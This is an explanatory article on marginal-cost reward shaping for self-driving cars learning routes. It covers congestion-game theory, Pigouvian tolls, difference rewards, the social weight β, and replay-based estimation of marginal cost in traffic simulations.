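# Marginal-cost reward shaping: aligning self-interested learning agents with collective welfare

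## Why self-interested learning agents can leave everyone worse off

Marginal-cost reward shaping is a method for training several learning agents that share something limited, such as road space. It subtracts from each agent's reward an amount proportional to the harm that agent causes the others. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for self-driving cars and tested it in traffic simulations. The ideas behind it are much older. Economists worked out in the 1920s what a driver on a crowded road should pay, and game theorists have since studied how much a group can lose when nobody charges its members for the harm they cause each other.

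### Learning from rewards

A learning agent is a program that picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its later choices to increase that reward. Nobody tells the agent which action is correct, so it has to try them. Over many rounds, or episodes, it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. This is called reinforcement learning. In a daily commute, for example, each car can be an agent and each day an episode. The car observes which routes the cars ahead of it have taken, picks a route from a short list, and drives it. Its reward is its travel time with a minus sign, so a 12-minute trip gives a reward of −12 and a 9-minute trip gives a higher reward of −9. The reward doesn't include other cars' travel times.

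A single learning car in steady traffic can easily find the better route by driving each one a few times and comparing the average travel times. With ten learners, those averages go out of date, because the travel time on a road depends on how many of the other nine chose it, and their policies are still changing. A car that finds a road empty on Monday records a quick trip, but if the other nine have recorded the same thing, all ten may take that road on Tuesday. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary because the same choice in the same visible circumstances earns different rewards at different times.

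Experimenting adds to the problem. A learner has to try routes that seem worse now and then, or it will never discover that they have improved. If each of ten cars does this at random on one day in ten, then on about six days in ten a given car shares the roads with at least one other car that is off its usual route, and its reward partly reflects another car's experiment.

### Costs that nobody charges for

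Even agents that learned perfectly could do badly as a group if their choices had externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one choosing. The standard account goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, which distinguishes an investment's private net product, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which counts everyone's gains and losses. Self-interest tends to equalize private returns across the economy, but it doesn't equalize social returns where the two differ.

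In Pigou's everyday examples, factory smoke damages buildings across a town and adds to everyone's laundry bills, rabbits from a landowner's game preserve spread onto a neighbor's fields, and motor cars wear out public roads. In each case the injured people have no practical way to collect payment. Two parties to a contract can rewrite it, but that doesn't help when the harm falls on a third party. Pigou proposed that the state tax harmful activities and pay a bounty on activities with uncompensated benefits. He cited the British petrol duty and motor-car licence, whose proceeds went to the roads, as an incomplete example already in force.

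McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, reconstructs the history of the application to traffic. The first edition of Pigou's book, in 1920, contained a short passage about carts choosing between two roads. Pigou used it to argue that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, not to illustrate externalities. He later abandoned that claim, and he dropped the roads from the second edition in 1924. That same year, the American economist Frank Knight published a critique with a fuller version of the example. Transport economists picked it up in the 1950s, and it has been a starting point for the theory of road tolls ever since.

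Knight's version has a wide road with a poor surface, which never gets congested, and a better but narrow road, which slows down as trucks join it. Truckers keep joining the narrow road until a trip on it costs as much as a trip on the wide one. At that point somebody could move a single truck to the wide road at no cost to its driver, and every truck still on the narrow road would go faster. The mathematics is brief. Let V be the number of trucks on the narrow road, C(V) the cost of a trip there, and C₁ the fixed cost of a trip on the wide road. Truckers left to themselves stop switching when

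C(V) = C₁.

The total cost for all trucks is lowest when

C(V) + V × dC/dV = C₁.

The extra term, V × dC/dV, is the rise in trip cost that one more truck causes, multiplied by the number of trucks affected. A toll equal to this term makes the two equations match. Knight added that a private owner of the narrow road seeking to maximize toll revenue would set the same toll.

Economists often use "marginal cost" for the whole left-hand side of the second equation, including the driver's own trip. In marginal-cost reward shaping, the term covers only the part that others bear.

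### Ten drivers and two roads

Game theorists call such situations congestion games, a class that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. Each user picks a combination of resources from those available to them, as a driver picks the road segments that make up a route. The cost of using a resource depends only on how many users pick it. A user's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources they pick, and the system cost is the sum of all users' costs.

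In a simple example, ten drivers make the same trip every morning, taking either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes 10 minutes, while the narrow road takes one minute for each driver on it. If n drivers take the narrow road, the total travel time for all ten is n × n + (10 − n) × 10 minutes.

| Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes per trip on the narrow road | Total driver-minutes |
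|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 9 | 9 | 91 |
| 8 | 8 | 84 |
| 7 | 7 | 79 |
| 6 | 6 | 76 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 |
| 4 | 4 | 76 |

A selfish equilibrium is a state in which no driver can shorten their own trip by changing only their own route. Traffic engineers call it the user equilibrium or Wardrop equilibrium, after J. G. Wardrop, who published the condition in 1952. Eight drivers on the narrow road is not an equilibrium, since either of the two on the wide road could switch and arrive in 9 minutes instead of 10. Nine is an equilibrium, because the remaining driver's trip would still take 10 minutes after switching. Ten is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by leaving. Self-interested drivers therefore end up with nine or ten on the narrow road, for a total of 91 or 100 driver-minutes.

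The social optimum is the combination of choices with the lowest total cost. Here it puts five drivers on each road, for a total of 75 minutes. A sixth driver on the narrow road would save 4 minutes but add a minute to the trip of each of the five already there, so the group would lose a minute. A tenth would save nothing and add a total of 9 minutes to the other nine drivers' trips. Neither driver's own travel time includes the delay to others. Knight's equations give the same result if traffic is treated as a continuous quantity instead of whole cars. In that case C(V) is V, one more car adds one minute, and the optimum solves V + V = 10.

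At the optimum, five people take 5 minutes and five take 10 on any one morning. Nobody is worse off than in the equilibrium where all ten use the narrow road. Compared with the equilibrium where nine use it, five drivers save 4 minutes each and four lose a minute each. If the ten took turns on the narrow road, each would average 7.5 minutes, against 9.1 or 10 when they all act in their own interest, and in that sense self-interest leaves every one of them worse off.

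Dividing the worst equilibrium by the optimum gives 100/75, or about 1.33. The price of anarchy is the highest value this ratio can reach across a class of games. Paccagnan and colleagues list it as 2.5 for congestion games in which costs rise linearly with the number of users. The figure is 9.58 if costs can rise with the square of the number of users, and 41.54 if they can rise with the cube. These figures are for the worst possible networks, and the harm in ordinary towns can be far smaller. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated the German city of Ingolstadt with 40% of its vehicles replaced by cars that learned to minimize their own travel times. Travel times for the other vehicles rose by 1.7%, which is a small externality per trip but adds up over a city's many trips.

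### When learners fail to find the good routes

In the ten-driver example, perfect learners would still waste 16 to 25 driver-minutes every morning, and faster learning would only get them to the bad equilibrium sooner. Conversely, the rewards may already favor the right routes, but the agents may take years to find them or never find them.

*Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) isolates this second problem in a simulated network with two crossing routes, where cars on the shorter route must give way to cars on the longer one. Human drivers, modeled as favoring whichever route has served them best, first repeat the trip until their choices settle. Then some of them switch to self-driving cars that start learning from scratch. Psarou (2026), summarizing the group's work in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous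 Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the individually best solution in this network is also the best for traffic as a whole, so a bad equilibrium cannot explain a bad result. The problem is also small. Even with ten learning cars choosing between two routes, a planner with access to the simulator could check all 1,024 combinations.

Psarou, Akman and colleagues trained the cars with seven standard algorithms. Three are independent-learner versions of deep Q-learning (IDQN), proximal policy optimization (IPPO) and soft actor-critic (ISAC), in which each car treats the others as part of its environment. The other four, MAPPO, MASAC, VDN and QMIX, pool information across the cars during training, but each car chooses alone afterwards. Some algorithms never found the best routes. Others found them only after a number of simulated days equivalent to several years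 of real commuting.

Results were worse under more realistic conditions. When departure times varied from day to day, the cars failed to reach the optimum even after long training on the two-route network. In further experiments the human drivers could also adapt to the cars, so each car had to learn while the drivers' behavior was changing too. On a model of Ingolstadt's real streets, the cars again missed the optimum after many episodes, and travel times kept fluctuating.

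Selfishly trained cars also slow down human drivers. In later runs on the two-route network by Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, people who shared the road with these cars averaged between 64 and 70 seconds per trip at the end of training, depending on the algorithm. They averaged only about 51 seconds when a marginal-cost reward had led the cars to the optimal routes. The difficulty extends beyond this toy network. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) found in *URB*, a benchmark for urban routing algorithms, that learning cars rarely did better than human drivers, despite lengthy training.

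How much this matters for an actual city depends on where the cars learn. The several years of commuting they need would do little harm if a company could simulate them on its own computers and release only the finished policy. Psarou, Akman and colleagues reply that simulation is not enough, because nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes. Cars would then have to finish their training on real streets, adding to congestion and emissions while human drivers changed their habits in response. Psarou and colleagues conclude that city authorities should monitor and test the routing algorithms that car companies propose. Their argument is convincing for the last stage of training, where the fit to real drivers matters most. It is less convincing as a claim that all of the training would affect the city, and the group's own later simulations of Ingolstadt train the cars against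 a fixed model of human behavior before they go on the road.

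## The reward formula and the weight on other people's costs

In the ten-driver example, the tenth driver on the narrow road adds a total of 9 minutes to other people's trips, and that driver's reward would be the same if those 9 minutes did not exist. Marginal-cost reward shaping puts them into the reward. For a learning agent j, the shaped reward is

rⱼ(u) = −eⱼ(u) − β × Σᵢ≠ⱼ [eᵢ(u) − eᵢ(u₋ⱼ)].

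Here u is the list of everybody's choices on one day, with one route for each driver, and u₋ⱼ is the same list without agent j. Agent j's own cost, such as its travel time in minutes, is eⱼ(u). The term eᵢ(u₋ⱼ) is the time driver i would have taken in the removal counterfactual, a replay of the same day in which j stays off the road and everyone else makes the same choices. Each bracket is the delay that j's presence causes one other driver, and the sum Σ of the brackets over all the other drivers is j's marginal cost. When the social weight β is 0, only j's own travel time counts, which is the selfish reward. At β = 1, a minute of somebody else's delay counts as much as a minute of j's own travel time, and above 1 it counts for more.

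Suppose five of the ten drivers take the narrow road, and each trip takes 5 minutes. If one of them stayed at home, the other four would take only 4 minutes each, so that driver's marginal cost is 4 and the reward is −5 − 4β. On the wide road the reward is −10 for any β, because adding or removing one car doesn't change the other drivers' travel time.

Psarou and colleagues use this form of the formula in their 2026 simulations of Ingolstadt. Their sum covers every other vehicle, including human-driven ones, although only the self-driving cars learn from the reward.

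### A weight of one

Write T(u) for the total cost of all agents, and Tⱼ for the total cost the others would have without j. The sum in the formula then equals T(u) − eⱼ(u) − Tⱼ, and the reward becomes

rⱼ(u) = −(1 − β) × eⱼ(u) − β × T(u) + β × Tⱼ.

In the replay behind Tⱼ, agent j is off the road, so it makes no difference which route j had picked. As long as the others' choices stay fixed, Tⱼ is a constant for j. It shifts j's reward by the same amount on every route and cannot change which route is best. At β = 1 the own-cost term disappears as well, which leaves

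rⱼ(u) = −T(u) + Tⱼ.

If only j switches routes, its reward changes by the same amount as the total cost T, in the opposite direction, so an agent gains from switching exactly when the total falls. For example, with five drivers on each road, T is 75 minutes. Without one of the narrow-road drivers, four people would take 4 minutes and five would take 10, so Tⱼ is 66 and that driver's reward is −9. If the driver moves to the wide road, T rises to 76 and the reward falls to −10.

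This makes T a potential function of the shaped game, meaning a single function of everyone's choices that tracks an agent's gain or loss whenever that agent alone switches routes. The sign is reversed here, since a lower T means a higher reward. The social optimum must then be an equilibrium, because T is already at its minimum and no single switch can lower it. If agents switch one at a time, and only when switching raises their own reward, they must eventually stop, because T falls with every switch and there are finitely many combinations of routes. They may stop at a combination worse than the optimum, where no single agent can lower T but two switching together could.

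All of this applies beyond roads. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) gives the same identity for any group of players with a common welfare function. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) lists it among the standard rules for deriving individual payoffs from a global objective.

Researchers in multi-agent learning call the reward at β = 1 the difference reward. It is the group's reward, here −T, minus what that reward would have been without agent j. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer promoted it from 1999 onwards as the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) applies the difference reward to routers in a data network and proves the central fact in the same way. The proof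 also works if any fixed action replaces the agent's own, so a designer can compare the agent's choice with a default action instead of removing the agent.

A designer could get the same alignment by giving every agent −T. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) calls two games strategically equivalent if each player's costs differ between them only by a term that the player's own choice doesn't affect. Tⱼ is such a term, so the two rewards have the same equilibria. They also lead to identical paths under the replicator dynamic, an idealized model of learning in which agents continuously shift towards choices that do better than their average. Subtracting Tⱼ is useful in practice because real learners have to estimate payoffs from experience, and the subtraction removes much of the noise that other agents create.

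The proof assumes that nobody reacts to j's choice within the same day, which is not quite true of the traffic simulations. The self-driving cars of Psarou and colleagues set off one after another, and each observes travel-time estimates based on cars that left earlier. If j takes a different route, a later car may see different estimates and change its own route. The replay uses the routes that the later cars actually took, so Tⱼ can vary with j's choice. The simulated human drivers draw their routes from fixed distributions and don't react, so the problem arises only among the learning cars. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* avoids the problem in theory by removing an agent's whole "effect set", which is everything its choice would alter. The effect set is hard to identify in practice, and the paper describes its estimate for the routers as "clearly rather poor".

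The cancellation also requires the differences to enter the sum unchanged. For the first version of the reward, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca et al., 2025) passed each bracket through the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, to limit the influence of extreme values. As a result, Tⱼ no longer separates from the rest of the sum, and T is no longer the potential at β = 1. With travel times in seconds, a delay of 2 seconds counts as 0.96 and a delay of 30 seconds as practically 1. Suppose one route delays a single driver by 30 seconds and another delays three drivers by 2 seconds each. The plain sums are 30 and 6, but the squeezed sums are about 1.0 and 2.9, so the marginal-cost term would also penalize the first route less, even though it causes five times as much total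 delay.

That version also weights the agent's own travel time separately, so its β values, which go up to 200, are not comparable with those in the formula above. The 2026 version dropped both features. In some of the 2025 runs, the sum covered only the other self-driving cars. With plain differences and β = 1, the potential under such a reward would be the self-driving cars' combined travel time, and delays to human drivers would not count.

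### Other weights

For any other β, Tⱼ still plays no part in the choice, and an agent acts as if its cost were

(1 − β) × eⱼ(u) + β × T(u).

Hoefer and Skopalik (2008), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, studied this mixture as a model of partly altruistic people. Since T includes j's own cost, the mixture equals j's own cost plus β times everyone else's. Some papers scale the weight differently. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, use the same mixture and show that a version with weight 1 − ξ on one's own cost and ξ on the combined cost of the others converts to it with β = ξ/(1 − ξ). A ξ of one half therefore means β = 1, and a ξ of one third means β = 0.5. Chen and colleagues exclude weights above 1 because they take altruism to mean caring about others at most as much as about oneself, but a programmer can choose a higher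 weight.

An agent will make a switch that helps it and hurts others if its saving is larger than the weight β times their loss. It therefore gives up the switch when β reaches its saving divided by their loss. When a switch is good for both the agent and the others, or bad for both, no positive β changes the decision. Psarou and colleagues rely on that case when they argue that shaping leaves the equilibrium of their two-route network unchanged, however large β becomes.

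In the ten-driver example, the two interests conflict. If k drivers are already on the narrow road, another driver who joins them takes k + 1 minutes and delays each of them by a minute. The shaped cost of joining is k + 1 + βk, compared with 10 on the wide road. At β = 1 the shaped cost is 2k + 1, so a fifth driver joins at 9, but a sixth would face 11 and stays on the wide road. The only equilibrium has five drivers on the narrow road, which is also the social optimum.

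| Social weight β | Drivers on the narrow road in equilibrium | Total driver-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 or 10 | 91 or 100 |
| 0.5 | 6 or 7 | 76 or 79 |
| 1 | 5 | 75 |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 79 or 76 |
| 5 | 2 | 84 |
| above 8 | 1 | 91 |

Where the table has two numbers, one driver is indifferent between the roads. A weight of 0.5 already removes most of the waste, reducing the worst equilibrium from 100 minutes to 79. Any β between 0.8 and 1.25 leads to the optimum of five drivers. A sixth driver would save 4 minutes but add 5 to the others' total travel time, so that driver stays away when β is above 0.8. The fifth saves 5 minutes and adds 4 to the others' total, so that driver joins when β is below 1.25.

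Too much weight on other people's costs leaves the narrow road underused. At β = 2, the fifth driver takes the wide road, although the group would be better off if that driver took the narrow one. When β is above 8, even the second driver takes the wide road, giving up a saving of 8 minutes to spare one person a delay of 1 minute. Nine people then spend 10 minutes each on the wide road while one drives alone on the narrow road, and the total of 91 minutes is no better than in the milder of the two selfish equilibria. Raising β further does not increase the total in this example, because the first driver on the narrow road delays nobody and always gains by taking it. In the Ingolstadt simulations, overall travel times were also worse when the weight was too high.

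### A potential for every weight

Rosenthal found in 1973 that congestion games have a potential function even when everyone is selfish. The function, Φ, is a sum over all the roads. A road with n users contributes the cost of a trip with one user, plus the cost with two users, and so on up to n. When a driver switches routes, Φ loses the last term for each road the driver leaves, which was the driver's cost there, and gains a new last term for each road the driver joins, which is the driver's new cost there. So Φ always changes by the same amount as the switching driver's own cost.

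With n drivers on the narrow road, Φ is (1 + 2 + … + n) + 10 × (10 − n). It equals 65 with five drivers there and 55 with nine or ten. Selfish drivers who start from the social optimum lower Φ from 65 to 55 and raise T from 75 to 91 or 100.

An agent with social weight β puts 1 − β on its own cost, which Φ tracks, and β on the total cost. If everyone has the same β, the potential is therefore

(1 − β) × Φ + β × T,

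as Hoefer and Skopalik note for weights from 0 to 1. The algebra is the same above 1. At β = 0.5 this mixed potential is 68.5 with either six or seven drivers on the narrow road and higher for every other number, in agreement with the table. Since a finite game always has some combination of choices with the lowest potential, a congestion game with a common β always has an equilibrium.

With unequal weights, that guarantee fails. Hoefer and Skopalik's counterexample has three selfish drivers, one social driver with β = 1, and two identical roads. A trip takes 4 minutes with one car on the road, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four. With two cars on each road, the total is 32 minutes. The social driver switches roads because having three cars on one road and one on the other lowers the total to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31 minutes. A selfish driver on the crowded road can then cut a 9-minute trip to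 8 minutes by switching to the other road. That restores two cars on each road, the social driver switches again, and the drivers never settle. This happens because the delays follow an unusual pattern, in which a second car slows a road far more than a third does.

Unequal weights matter for self-driving cars because they will share the road with people, whose β the programmer can't set. Hoefer and Skopalik also show that if delays on every road rise linearly with the number of users, an equilibrium exists for any mix of weights from 0 to 1, and drivers who keep making improving switches one at a time always reach one. Their proof uses a modified potential: when driver j makes a switch that lowers j's shaped cost, the potential falls by 3/(1 + βⱼ) times that reduction. The two roads in the ten-driver example meet the condition on delays. With seven selfish drivers and three at β = 1, the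 seven take the narrow road, the three take the wide one, and the total is 79. With quadratic delays in a general network, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for all cases.

### The same charge as a road toll

In a congestion game the removal counterfactual has a simple form. If a trip on a road takes d(n) minutes with n users, removing one of them saves each of the others d(n) − d(n − 1) minutes. The marginal cost of a route is the sum over its roads of

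(n − 1) × [d(n) − d(n − 1)].

A road authority could charge this amount as a toll on each road. Drivers who add their tolls to their travel time would then face the same cost as a learning agent with a shaped reward at β = 1. On the narrow road with five cars, the toll is worth 4 minutes.

Knight's toll is the version for continuous traffic. If x units of traffic on a road take ℓ(x) minutes each, the toll is x × ℓ′(x), where ℓ′ is the rate at which the trip time rises with traffic. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) models an altruistic driver's cost on a road as ℓ(x) + x × ℓ′(x) and describes marginal-cost pricing as a way to induce "artificial altruism". Brown calls the whole expression, including the driver's own delay, the marginal cost. For five cars on the narrow road, the continuous toll is 5 minutes instead of 4, because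 it multiplies the slowdown by all five cars rather than just the other four. The difference matters little when each car is a tiny part of the traffic.

*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) uses the potential Φ to explain the toll's effect. In continuous traffic, each road's part of Φ is the area under its cost curve from zero to its current traffic x. The toll changes the curve from ℓ(x) to ℓ(x) + x × ℓ′(x), which is the derivative of x × ℓ(x). The area is then x × ℓ(x), the total time drivers spend on that road, so selfish drivers who pay the toll minimize total travel time. The paper assumes that the toll never falls as traffic grows and, as is usual, leaves toll payments out of the social cost. Paccagnan and colleagues show that with whole cars, a social optimum is still an equilibrium under marginal-cost tolls, but worse equilibria can also exist.

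Unlike shaped rewards, tolls work through money, so their effect depends on how much each driver will pay to save a minute. Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, where reinforcement learners paid marginal-cost tolls and valued time and money differently. The paper's algorithm, GTQ-learning, includes a mechanism that makes the agents report their preferences truthfully. A shaped reward measures both its parts in minutes, and the programmer sets the exchange rate between them by choosing β.

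### Tolls that are wrong by a fixed factor

A toll authority that misjudges the value of time accidentally sets β to something other than 1. If it assumes that a minute is worth 20 cents and drivers value it at 40, its tolls have half the intended weight, and drivers behave as if β were 0.5. *Marginal Cost Pricing with a Fixed Error Factor in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Boyles and colleagues, 2019) analyzes continuous traffic when every toll is too high or too low by the same factor. That factor is equivalent to the weight on other people's costs, so it appears as β below.

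They first show that the resulting traffic minimizes (1 − β) × Φ + β × T, the continuous form of the mixed potential. From this they prove that the total travel time never rises as β goes from 0 to 1. The argument, slightly shortened, compares two weights in that range. Let w = β/(1 − β), which grows with β. The traffic at each weight minimizes Φ + w × T, so neither pattern of traffic can beat the other at its own weight:

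Φ₁ + w₁T₁ ≤ Φ₂ + w₁T₂ and Φ₂ + w₂T₂ ≤ Φ₁ + w₂T₁.

Adding the two inequalities and canceling the Φ terms leaves (w₂ − w₁) × (T₂ − T₁) ≤ 0, so if w₂ is larger than w₁, T₂ can't be larger than T₁. Tolls that are uniformly too low are therefore never worse than no tolls. A similar comparison shows that above β = 1 the total never falls as the weight increases.

Tolls that are too high carry no such guarantee. Sharon and colleagues give the example of two roads, one where a trip's time equals the fraction of traffic on the road and one where it is always C. If C is 2 or more, total travel time is lowest when everyone takes the first road, which they do without tolls. As β grows without limit, drivers care only about not delaying others, and they all move to the second road. Total travel time is then C times what it was without tolls, and C can be arbitrarily large.

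Sharon and colleagues computed equilibria for six standard test cases to see how much these errors matter on realistic networks. The percentages below are calculated from their totals.

| Network | Half the correct toll | Correct toll | Double the correct toll | Drivers ignore their own time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | −3.7% | −3.8% | −3.8% | −3.4% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | −2.7% | −3.0% | −2.8% | +15.2% |
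| Anaheim | −1.6% | −1.8% | −1.5% | +9.1% |
| Chicago (sketch) | −2.1% | −2.3% | −2.1% | +6.8% |
| Chicago (regional) | −4.7% | −5.1% | −4.6% | +13.5% |
| Philadelphia | −3.1% | −3.4% | −3.1% | −0.1% |

Each figure is the change in total travel time compared with no toll. Half the correct toll achieved at least 89% of the possible saving on every network, and double the correct toll achieved at least 85%. The losses are small because, near the optimum, moving a little traffic from one road to another saves about as much time as it adds. They are also small in the ten-driver example if its traffic is continuous. Both β = 0.5 and β = 2 then cut the total from 100 minutes with no toll to about 77.8, which is 89% of the possible saving, since the minimum is 75.

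Sharon and colleagues are a little too optimistic in concluding that a planner can find the right factor by trial and error. They reason that any local optimum must be the global one, but a total that never rises can still stay flat. Suppose the wide road took 15 minutes instead of 10. All the continuous traffic would then stay on the narrow road for every β up to 0.5, although the best division has a quarter of it on the wide road. A planner who raised the tolls from zero in small steps would see no improvement at first and might give up. With whole cars, the proof is also limited to the choices that minimize the mixed potential, and a game can have other equilibria.

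The same group also tested a more realistic traffic model, in which queues build up and dissolve over time and drivers differ in how they value time. The theorems don't apply to this model, and the tolls were approximations. On networks for Sioux Falls, downtown Austin and uptown San Antonio, total travel time still fell to a minimum as the factor rose and then climbed again.

All of these results concern an error that is the same everywhere. Sharon and colleagues show that an uneven error can be worse, using an example with two identical roads. Without tolls, traffic divides equally between the roads, which is also optimal. Adding the same toll to both roads changes nothing, however wrong the toll is. But if the toll is wrong on only one road, some drivers move to the other, and the total travel time rises above what it was without tolls.

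## How the marginal cost is measured or estimated

On a road where the delay depends only on the number of cars, the toll formula gives the marginal cost directly. In real traffic, however, cars wait for each other at junctions, queues spill back into side streets, and a driver can delay people who never use the same road. Psarou and colleagues therefore measure the marginal cost by simulating the same day again with one car removed. This captures every kind of delay that the simulator models, but it takes a lot of computing. Methods that need less computing estimate the marginal cost from quantities that a car or a road authority can observe, but they rely on stronger assumptions about traffic.

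### Replaying the day without one car

The replays run in SUMO, a traffic simulator that models the movement of each vehicle individually. One day of training goes as follows.

1. Simulate the day with everyone present. Human drivers draw their routes from fixed distributions, and each self-driving car picks a route using its current policy.
2. Store every vehicle's route, departure time and travel time, along with the random seed, which is the number that determines the simulator's random events.
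3. Take out one self-driving car and run the day again with the same seed. Everyone else leaves at the stored time and follows the stored route.
4. For each remaining vehicle, subtract its travel time in the replay from its travel time in the original run. The difference is the delay that the missing car caused.
5. Enter these delays in one column of a table, the marginal cost matrix. The total of the column is the missing car's marginal cost.
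6. Put the car back and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next self-driving car. Once all the columns are full, each car updates its policy using its own reward.

The seed matters because SUMO can add random variation to the traffic, so that the same routes produce different travel times. Suppose the two runs had different seeds, and each of the 1,034 other drivers in the Ingolstadt simulation gained or lost about a second by chance. Together, these changes would typically produce a net gain or loss of about 32 seconds, which could hide the effect of a single car.

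Psarou and colleagues (2025) print part of a matrix from the two-route network, covering three of the ten self-driving cars. Each column below represents a car that causes delay, and each row represents a car that is delayed.

| Delay in seconds | Caused by car 1 | Caused by car 3 | Caused by car 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To car 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| To car 3 | 21 | – | 9.6 |
| To car 5 | 0 | 1.2 | – |
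| Column total | 21 | 1.2 | 9.6 |

Cars 1 and 5 took the longer route, which has priority at the junction. Car 3 took the shorter one and had to wait there for both. Without car 1, car 3 would have arrived 21 seconds earlier. Car 5 set off after car 3 and still delayed it by 9.6 seconds, so a car's travel time can depend on choices that other cars make after it has left. Psarou and colleagues point out that this makes the environment even less stationary for a learner.

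The original matrix shows these delays as negative numbers because the pseudocode subtracts the travel time with the car from the travel time without it. The formula in the same paper reverses the order of subtraction. Anyone who reimplements the method has to check the sign, since the wrong one would reward cars for delaying others.

### Which drivers to include

The same replays can produce two different marginal costs, depending on which rows the programmer adds up. The 2025 paper calls the sum over the other self-driving cars the "AV group marginal" and the sum over all other drivers the "system marginal". If a car delays two self-driving cars and eight human drivers by 5 seconds each, the AV group marginal is 10 seconds and the system marginal is 50 seconds.

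Psarou and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sums in how fast cars learned on the two-route network. That network is an easy case because the same routes are best for both groups. In Ingolstadt, with 40% self-driving cars, the narrower sum would leave out 621 of the 1,034 other vehicles.

The narrower measure still has a practical advantage outside a simulator, because a fleet operator knows its own cars' travel times but would need outside data to know those of human drivers. A simulation provides both, so there is little reason to leave the human drivers out.

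### Squashing the delays

When travel times are in seconds, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) in the 2025 version makes all delays longer than about 3 seconds count almost the same, because tanh(3) is 0.995 and the function never exceeds 1.

Applied to the sample matrix, this nearly erases the differences between the cars.

| | Car 1 | Car 3 | Car 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay caused, in seconds | 21 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
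| Score after tanh, delays in seconds | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Score after tanh, delays in minutes | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Car 1 causes more than seventeen times as much delay as car 3, but its score is only 1.2 times as high. The score depends mostly on how many people a car delays and only slightly on how much time they lose. It treats benefits the same way, so if removing a car would slow one driver down by 4 seconds and speed another up by 4 minutes, the two effects cancel out in the score.

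The last row of the table shows that the result also depends on the unit of time, which is arbitrary. Measured in minutes, the same delays are small enough that tanh barely changes them, so the scores stay nearly proportional to the time lost. Two programmers could run the same simulation with the same β, one measuring delays in seconds and the other in minutes, and train cars with different priorities.

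Squashing with tanh breaks the exact link between reward and total travel time at β = 1. It also leaves a gap in the 2025 proof that shaping doesn't change the equilibrium. The proof applies tanh to the change in another driver's travel time when a car switches routes, whereas the actual reward applies tanh to the delay on each route separately and then takes the difference. The two results always have the same sign for a single driver, but may have different signs when summed over several drivers. The conclusion for the two-route network doesn't depend on this step, because Psarou and colleagues also checked all 1,024 combinations of routes by computer.

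The short conference version that Psarou and colleagues published in May 2026 still used tanh, and only the October 2026 paper on Ingolstadt dropped it.

### The cost of the replays

Each training day requires one replay per self-driving car. The Ingolstadt simulation has 1,035 vehicles, so if 40% are self-driving, each day requires about 414 replays. Over 10,000 days of training, this comes to about 4.14 million replays, compared with 10,000 runs for selfish cars. The replays don't depend on one another, so running them at the same time on enough computers shortens training but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

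Training requires a matrix only for the days that occur, so the number of replays is the number of cars times the number of days. The 2025 paper warned that the computation grows exponentially because the number of possible route combinations does, but this applies only to a complete table with a matrix for every combination. On the two-route network, a complete table covers 1,024 combinations and takes 10,240 replays, and each additional car more than doubles the number of replays. Larger cities still require a lot of computation without a complete table, since they have more cars to remove and each replay takes longer.

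To reduce the bill, Psarou and colleagues compute the marginal cost only for the cars whose route choices seem to matter most. The remaining self-driving cars get the selfish reward. The ranking relies on an impact score, Hᵢ, which they calculate from 800,000 simulated days with widely varying combinations of routes. For each car i and each of its four routes a, they average the total travel time of all vehicles over the days when the car took that route. The score is the standard deviation of the four averages:

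Hᵢ = Std over a of (average total travel time when car i takes route a).

For example, a car with four averages of 100,000, 100,020, 100,040 and 100,060 seconds would score about 22. In Ingolstadt, most vehicles scored around 30, and a smaller number scored well above or below that.

Replaying only the top 40% of self-driving cars takes about 1.66 million runs. The 800,000 sampled days used to rank the cars bring the total to about 2.46 million, roughly 40% fewer than the full method, and the travel times were close to those of the full method. Sampling accounts for about a third of this total. It uses as many runs as replaying 80 cars throughout training, so ranking reduces the total only if it excludes more than 80 cars. However, the same sample can be reused for many experiments on the same city. Over three training runs, the full method would need 12.4 million replays, while the selective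 method would need 5.8 million runs including the sampling, less than half as many.

The impact score compares a car's routes with one another, so it does not estimate the marginal cost, which compares the car's presence with its absence. Comparing routes makes sense for a ranking because a car that delays others equally on all its routes has the same marginal cost whichever it takes, and including that cost in the reward would not change its choice.

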